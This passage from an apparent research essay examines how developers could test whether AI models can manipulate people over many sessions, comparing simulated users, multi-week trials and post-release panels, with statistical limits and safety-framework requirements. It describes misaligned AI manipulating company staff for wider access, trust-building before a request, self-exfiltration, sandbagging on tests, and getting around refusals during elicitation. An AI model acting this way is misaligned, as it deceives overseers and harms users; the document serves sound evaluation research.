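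For experiments on persuasion, the gain could be even smaller. Researchers already use people's first answers to predict their final ones, so a simulator helps only if it improves on that prediction. A simulator that repeated each person's first answer could correlate strongly with the final answers, but the experiment would need just as many people. If a simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the variation that first answers don't explain, the experiment that needed 18,000 people to detect a repetition effect of 0.05 SD would need about 15,800. At $56 per person, this would save over $120,000, but the experiment would still be very large.

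Calibration also requires human data from the conditions under study. Researchers can correct a simulation of twenty sessions only if some real people complete all twenty. They can't ethically collect matching data for a simulation of someone losing their savings to a manipulative chatbot. They could use a correction estimated on a harmless topic, such as basic income, but this works only if the simulator makes the same errors on both topics.

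Even a fairly accurate simulator can give misleading results if its errors aren't corrected for. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was wrong by about 30%. This can happen when errors differ between experimental conditions. If simulated users overreact more to a steered model than to a neutral one, the extra overreaction is counted as part of the measured effect.

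### Why one conversation cannot validate twenty

A simulated user could match people perfectly after one conversation and be badly wrong after twenty. In the earlier example with different rates of forgetting, three users responded identically to the first session but ended with beliefs of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.99. A test limited to a single conversation could not show which of them was realistic.

Small errors can also accumulate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, GPT-5.2's answers differed from people's by an average of 0.07 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the same error recurred in every session and nothing offset it, it would reach about 1.5 points after twenty sessions, on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

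The models in that study needed a person's real opinion to start from, but in a longer simulation only the first session can start from one. Every later session starts from an opinion the simulation produced, and the study calls the resulting loss of accuracy "simulation drift".

It is also difficult to make simulated users remember as people do. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on ten memory tasks and found that telling a model to act like someone with limited memory generally did not achieve this. Forcing the model to compress what it had read into four slots worked better. But in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) found that even simulators that remembered about as much as people made different mistakes, forgetting facts rather than misremembering them as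 people did.

This difference could matter a great deal for manipulation. Someone who hears that a bank "may be at risk" could remember a week later having heard that it was failing, and a manipulator could build on that false memory. A simulated user that had forgotten the remark would have no such memory for the manipulator to use.

Some processes barely occur in a single conversation, such as growing bored, becoming suspicious or deciding not to come back. Mitchell and colleagues add that it is hard to keep a simulated person consistent while letting their life change, and that simulators have limited ability to reveal risks absent from their training data. Tests of long simulations often measure something easier than resemblance to people. Gong and colleagues, for example, checked whether their simulated lives stayed consistent and kept developing, but a simulated life can do both without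 resembling a real person's.

To validate a simulator over many sessions, researchers need data from real people over many sessions. Several of the trials described earlier could provide it, and so could *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), which followed 24 people who talked to a voice assistant with memory on ten days.

| Human data | Contact | What the simulation should reproduce |
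|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks | A covert effect of about 0.03 SD and an effect of 0.36 SD from one open conversation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Closeness growing about as fast without memory as with it |
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | Warm versions losing most of their advantage in engagement |
| *Talk2AI* | Four weekly conversations | Most people's ratings staying in the same band from week to week |
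| *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* | Ten daily sessions | People who feel remembered disclosing more in the next session |

Experiments that found small or null effects in people are particularly good tests of simulated users, because simulations tend to produce effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

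A simulator should also reproduce how much people differ and how many drop out, since it could match an average for the wrong reasons. Researchers could adjust it using data from half of the participants and test it on the rest, so that it isn't tuned to the answers it is tested on.

Researchers also need to rule out that the language model already had access to the results. Kirk and colleagues reserved their donation results for a separate paper, so other researchers could run a blind test by publishing predictions from simulated users before those results come out.

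### Ranking models and finding failures

Many researchers claim only that a simulator might show which model is more persuasive, or uncover behaviour that developers need to fix, even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

A simulator that exaggerates every model's effect by the same factor, such as doubling it, still ranks the models correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if the simulator overreacts to one style of persuasion. Suppose one model moves people by 6 points and another, which relies on repetition, moves them by 4. If the simulator overreacts to repetition and adds 3 points to the second model's effect, that model will wrongly rank first.

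The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from tutoring and writing tasks rather than tests of influence. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing. When the researchers gave simulated users detailed profiles, ratings of the assistants in simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. With a plainer prompt, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation.

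These results are encouraging, but persuasion may be a harder test. The researchers drew the profiles partly from the same conversations the simulators had to imitate, which gave the simulators unusually good information. The correlations were also calculated across combinations of assistant and task type, so some of the agreement could come from difficult problems getting lower ratings with every assistant. For writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones. Leading models may differ much less in persuasiveness than a weak assistant differs from a strong one.

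Hullman and colleagues also review evidence from social science. In two large collections of experiments, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.85 in one and 0.5 in the other, although the models exaggerated the effects. In a smaller study, simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. Simulators can therefore help researchers choose between options with very different effects, but they are less useful when the differences are small.

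The restating program came second with one simulator and last with another, which is the strongest evidence against relying on rankings. This result also shows why training a persuader against simulated users is risky, since the persuader could learn to repeat itself because repetition works on the simulator. Moore and colleagues warn that a simulator unlike people can systematically favour the wrong strategies.

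Simulated users are easier to defend when the aim is to find failures. If a model invents a deadline to get a simulated pensioner to transfer money, the transcript is evidence of what the model did, whether or not a real pensioner would have paid. The simulated user only has to be plausible enough to bring out the behaviour. Tests with only cooperative simulated users will still miss what the model does when people argue, hesitate or refuse, so testers should include simulated users who do these things.

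Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. In persuasion studies, the tests with people should include the models on which simulators disagree most. Testing several hundred people could then show which simulator to trust for a particular comparison, at least within one conversation.

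## Can these methods show that a model lacks the capability?

None of the three methods can show by itself that a model is unable to manipulate people over many sessions.

| | Repeated-contact experiment | Product panel | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $56 per person in payments | A few dollars per person per survey | Roughly $1 to $12 per simulated user for 20 sessions |
| Time | Three months or more | Months to years, and only after release | Hours to days |
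| Causal strength | Strong, because of random assignment | Weak, unless the company randomises a change to the product | Strong, but only for effects on simulated users |
| Realism | Real people, paid to keep talking | Real people using a product as they please | A real model with artificial people |
| Elicitation | Ethical limits | None | As much as the developer can afford |
| Relationship-building | Good over weeks | Can follow it for years, but seldom explain it | Poor, because the designer decides how trust grows |
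| Gradual steering | Good for average effects on harmless subjects, with thousands of people | Poor, unless researchers know which way the chatbot was pushing | Shows what a model tries, but not how well it would work on people |
| Rare severe harm | Poor, because of small samples and ethical limits | Best of the three, but only after people have come to harm | Shows harmful behaviour, but not how many people would suffer from it |

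A developer could still combine the methods to make an inability argument. For multi-session manipulation, the argument needs five premises:

1. The test brought out the model's best effort.
2. The people tested stand for the people at risk.
3. The test lasted long enough to cover the threat.
4. The study could have detected a harmful effect.
5. Later changes to the model don't matter.

If a developer were 90% sure of each premise, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only 59%.

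A developer arguing that a model lacks the capability also has to specify which outcome would be harmful, because, as Li and colleagues point out, good advice also changes what people believe and do. Leading models already change people's opinions in one conversation and outdo skilled human persuaders, so a developer can't credibly claim that they are unable to persuade. It might make the narrower claim that a model couldn't get more than one user in 1,000 to hand over their savings within three months.

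### Bringing out the model's best effort

Companies usually train models not to manipulate people, so a model may do badly in a test because it refuses to try. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing a version that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, giving the model extra training in manipulation, or using prompts that get around its refusals. The paper is about an AI that manipulates employees of the company that built it, for example to gain access to restricted systems, but the same methods would work for other kinds of manipulation.

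A developer can try to elicit manipulation without restraint only when the users are simulated. A panel of real users involves no elicitation, and the assistant in the eight-week experiment was deliberately given a restrained instruction. A developer could train several manipulative versions against simulated users, then test them on people with a harmless subject, because some versions will have learned tricks that work only on simulators. To find the best version, the developer could first test each in single conversations with about 390 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between any two versions. But the version that persuades best in one conversation may not be the best over twenty. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warm versions lost most of their early advantage in engagement.

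A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it recognises a test and expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues note that deceiving evaluators like this would itself be a form of manipulation. They describe a check that adds random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is sandbagging may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Testing each noise level with human participants would require a separate group talking to the model for weeks, so this check is practical only with simulated users. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no current method reliably prevents sandbagging.

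Even an honest and thorough effort to bring out a capability can't show that nobody will bring out more of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks, acknowledges that others may put far more effort into this than the company puts into its tests. In the largest single-session political study, one extra step raised a small model's effect by half. A developer should therefore claim that a model lacks the capability only if the measured effect is well below the harmful level.

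### People missing from the sample

Of the 3,160 people in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 52% were Democrats and 16% were Republicans. Among registered voters in the same states, the shares were 39% and 31%. Researchers can correct for a known imbalance by giving more weight to the Republicans' answers, but they can't do this for people who never take part, such as children or anyone in the middle of a psychotic episode.

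Even a representative sample would contain few vulnerable people. If 1% of users are especially vulnerable, a sample of 3,160 would include about 32. If none of the 32 came to harm, the true rate of harm among vulnerable users could still be about 9%. Researchers could estimate this rate more precisely by recruiting hundreds of vulnerable people, but that would expose them to a manipulative model, which an ethics committee would be most likely to forbid. Panels and donated logs can include vulnerable people because those people already use chatbots.

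Other possible targets are rare because of their jobs. Dassanayake and colleagues want tests to cover people like those the model will interact with in use, in their case the staff of an AI company. A company with 1,000 employees can't supply thousands of fresh participants, and members of the public may respond differently from engineers who work with these models every day. Results can also vary by country, as they did in the single-session tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

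### Threats that outlast the test

A test of gradual steering needs to last longer when the steering's effects fade more slowly. In the simple model used earlier, each weekly conversation adds the same amount to the shift, and a share *r* of the shift remains from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the shift is 1 − *r*ⁿ of its eventual maximum.

| Share that survives each week | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks | After a year |
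|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 46% | 93% |

A twelve-week trial would capture nearly the whole effect with the faster fading, but less than half of the eventual effect with the slower fading. Researchers can get evidence about which case applies by checking whether the effect is still growing in the final weeks.

This check doesn't work if the model waits before trying to manipulate anyone. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI that builds up a record of helpful safety research and then says it needs wider access to continue the work. Until that request, researchers would see nothing wrong in the weekly surveys. They can instruct the model to make its request in the last week of a trial, but this shows only what it can do after building trust for twelve weeks.

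The longest trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted twelve weeks, but they also cite cases of real harm that developed over several months. Simulations can cover years of simulated time, but only panels can follow real people for that long. Li and colleagues argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's replies does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. They apply this even to multi-turn tests if the assessors judge only the final answer.

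### What a null result rules out

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Suppose two trials both find exactly no difference between people given a steered model and people given a neutral one. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28 SD. With 5,000 in each group, it runs from −0.04 to 0.04 SD. If an effect of 0.1 SD would be harmful, only the larger trial provides evidence of safety.

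A developer should decide before the trial what the smallest harmful effect would be, and claim that the model lacks the capability only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below that level. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of meeting this standard requires as many people as an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Testing whether a model lacks the capability takes fewer people than measuring how much repetition adds. An inability argument depends on the total effect of many steered conversations, so the developer needs to compare only two groups. Under the earlier assumptions, ruling out a total effect of 0.05 SD would take about 4,500 people and $250,000, while detecting a repetition effect of that size would take 18,000 people and $1 million. The larger study could still be worth running once or twice, because developers could rely more on single-session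 tests if repetition turns out to add little.

The upper limit also depends on what researchers measure. The eight-week experiment put a fairly tight limit on the change in attitudes, but its 95% confidence interval for the hypothetical vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. A shift of 3.7 points would decide many close elections, so the vote result can look inconclusive even though the attitude result looks reassuring.

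### The rule of three

For severe harm, researchers count cases instead of averaging answers. If each person has a probability *p* of coming to harm, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose that none of the 3,160 people in the eight-week experiment had come to severe harm. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3/3,160, or 0.095%. If the sample were representative of a billion users, about 950,000 people would be severely harmed at that rate.

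That figure is too low for a steered model, because most participants never had one.

| People counted | Number | Highest compatible rate | People in a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the experiment | 3,160 | 0.095% | 950,000 |
| Those with the steered assistant | 1,422 | 0.21% | 2.1 million |
| Those who saw it mention basic income at least once | About 850 | 0.35% | 3.5 million |

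These limits also assume that researchers would notice every case. If a survey picked up only half of them, each limit would double.

A count of zero is unlikely anyway, because some people have a mental-health crisis in any two months whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to compare groups, which takes far more people. If 1% of people using a neutral model had a crisis during the study, detecting an increase to 1.1% would take about 163,000 people in each group. Among a billion users, that increase would mean a million extra crises.

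As an example of a stricter standard, Dassanayake and colleagues give 99% confidence that the model succeeds in less than 0.1% of attempts on each task. Meeting it takes about 4,600 attempts with no successes, or about 6,600 with one. When an attempt lasts several weeks, each attempt needs a new person, so at $56 per person, passing would cost at least about $258,000 per task.

Even a 0.1% success rate is high for a model that can try many times. If it makes independent attempts on 1,000 people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. As an example of an overall limit, Dassanayake and colleagues also suggest that a model should have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying itself out of the company. A model that succeeds in just under 0.1% of attempts would far exceed that limit unless other safeguards stop it.

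### Small shifts in many people and strong influence on one

A shift too small for any single voter to notice could decide an election. If 10 million people vote and a chatbot changes the result by 1 percentage point, that is 100,000 votes. To rule this out, a developer needs to show that the average effect across the population is below a very small limit.

Someone who wants to rob a pensioner or gain access to a company's systems needs to influence only one person, and can choose who it is. The average effect across participants is almost no guide to whether they could succeed. Suppose a model could shift one person in 1,000 by 2 SD and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.002 SD, and detecting it would take about 3.9 million people in each group. But a manipulator who could recognise the susceptible people would succeed nearly every time.

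Researchers can look for strong effects on individuals by comparing how many people in each group do something costly, such as giving away their whole bonus. They can also check whether final answers vary more among people who used the steered model. These checks are more informative than an average, but the rule of three still limits how rare an effect they can exclude. A safe result for elections therefore doesn't establish safety for fraud, and a developer needs to argue separately for each that the model lacks the capability.

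### Tests that outlast the model

Velez and colleagues began enrolling people on 22 June 2026, finished the final survey on 1 October and dated their paper 25 November. Their study took five months for eight weeks of steering, so one with twelve weeks would take about six months. By then the company may have replaced the model, given it new tools or turned on a memory feature.

A developer could compare the old and new versions in single conversations and, if the new one is no more persuasive, conclude that the old limit still applies. This assumes that one conversation predicts the effect of many, which the trial of warm and cold chatbots gives reason to doubt. The comparison also can't establish a limit for a new version that is more persuasive, which is when the developer most needs to know it.

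Another option is to keep a large group of people using a research platform all year and switch some of them, chosen at random, to each new version as it becomes available. This would avoid months of recruitment and let a developer start testing before release. But the trial would measure what the new version can do with people who already trust an earlier one. That is a realistic test for a company that updates its chatbot without asking users to start again.

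### What safety frameworks and regulators require

Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) relies on inability arguments by default. If tests show that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, the company considers its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. The manipulation level, which the company calls exploratory, covers models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording could include months of contact, but the framework doesn't require a test with more than one session. Akbulut and colleagues say the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card came from their single-session method.

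Google DeepMind's framework does cover later changes to a model. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company also reassesses a new version if it is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine the case for its safety. Google DeepMind largely judges for itself whether a version meets these conditions, and frontierrisk (2026) criticises the framework's limited external accountability in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

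The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Providers who follow it must define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the test. The code accepts both simulations and studies with people as evaluation methods.

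The code's appendices, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every provider must assess. They mention targeting both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so an average effect alone would not be enough. They also specifically mention "multi-turn interactions", but these can take place within one session, and the definition doesn't require several.

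A provider whose chatbot remembers its users might still find a single-session test hard to justify. The code requires testing to match how people are expected to use the model, including the software and tools around it. The most natural reading is that a chatbot with memory should be tested with that memory and given something to remember. But a provider could supply an invented history and still test only one conversation.

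The code's timetable also makes long studies difficult. The code gives 20 business days, about four weeks, as an example of the minimum time appropriate for most evaluations. Providers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and complete a new assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the old one. A twelve-week trial fits within six months only if recruitment and analysis are quick.

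| | Elicitation | Statistical standard | Are several sessions required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Suitable tools and computing power | Alert thresholds, without published figures for manipulation | No |
| EU code | State-of-the-art methods that at least match what likely misusers could do | Sample size and statistical power as signs of rigour, without figures | No |
| Dassanayake and colleagues | A version without refusals, extra training, or prompts that get around refusals | For example, 99% confidence of success below 0.1% on each task | No, although the threats they describe can unfold over many interactions |

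Dassanayake and colleagues also allow a developer to argue indirectly, by showing that the model lacks an ability that manipulation supposedly requires, such as understanding what other people think. They consider this weaker than testing manipulation itself. In the policy game described earlier, OpenAI's o3 often persuaded people under conditions in which it nearly always failed against a rational program, which supports their caution.

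### A staged programme

A developer could use simulated users, which cost the least, to decide what to test. It could then measure the effect with repeated-contact experiments, the most rigorous method, and use panels of real users, which run the longest, to find effects the other two missed.

| Stage | What the developer does | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tests manipulative versions of the model on several kinds of simulated user over months of simulated contact | Every major new model goes on to an experiment. A smaller update does so if it moves any kind of simulated user further than the last version tested on people, or uses a new tactic |
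| Repeated-contact experiment | Compares the most manipulative version with a neutral one over 8 to 12 weeks, on harmless subjects | If the upper limit is below the harmful level, the developer releases the model and starts a panel. Otherwise it adds safeguards or runs a larger trial |
| Panel | Follows users after release, and gives new features to randomly chosen users first | If users with a feature do worse than those without it, or similar severe cases appear, the developer restricts the model and repeats the earlier stages |

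A good result in simulation should never be enough to clear a major new model, since simulated users can be much harder to persuade than people. Simulation is more useful for choosing what to test on people. If the model tries to make simulated users distrust their friends, for example, the experiment with people should measure how much participants rely on others' advice.

Suppose the developer has set the harmful level at 0.1 SD. If the experiment's confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.06 SD, the result supports an inability argument for average effects on that subject. If it runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the effect could be above or below the harmful level, so the developer needs more participants or has to assume that the model is capable. If it runs from 0.12 to 0.20, the model is capable and the developer needs a different argument for releasing it. Dassanayake and colleagues describe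 two such arguments, one that safeguards would catch and stop the manipulation and the other that the model wouldn't attempt it.

The panel has to be much larger than the experiment to find rare harm. If researchers could reliably detect severe cases among a million users and found none, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, or 3,000 people in a billion. No survey is that reliable, but usage records could help identify people worth contacting, with their consent. The EU's AI Office has encouraged a similar combination. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a July 2026 meeting with companies that had signed the code, the Office explained how data on use after release can complement earlier tests.

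At the prices used earlier, the simulation would cost up to about $12,000 and the experiment about $250,000. Monthly surveys of 10,000 users at $2 each would add $240,000 a year. The total of about $500,000 excludes staff, software and the cost of running the models, but a leading AI company could easily afford it. Smaller developers might need to share a research platform.

### Objections to the programme

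The experiment's most serious weakness is that it uses harmless topics. The EU AI Act bans manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment. So any trial measures a milder substitute. Researchers can vary the topic and check whether results on one topic predict results on another, but they will always have to extrapolate to the worst cases.

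Critics could also object that the last stage uses the public as test subjects. That's partly true, but people will use the model after release whether or not anyone studies them, and the panel makes it more likely that someone notices the harm. The panel protects people much less when anyone can download the model, because the company can't recall the copies, so the developer needs stronger evidence before releasing such a model.

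Velez and colleagues would put less weight on capability. They argue that future evaluations should also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. Such measurements belong in the programme, especially for political persuasion. But finding that people rarely see such content doesn't show that the model is unable to manipulate them, and their exposure can increase when a company changes the chatbot's instructions.

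A developer also has a commercial interest in passing its own test. It could set the threshold for harm too high, choose a subject on which people rarely change their minds, or test a version of the model that is weak at manipulation. Publishing the threshold and analysis plan in advance would make this harder. Letting outside researchers do the elicitation would also help, because they would have no reason to want the model to fail at manipulation. The EU code already requires independent external evaluations in most cases, but outsiders would need access to the version without refusals and enough time to run a months-long trial.
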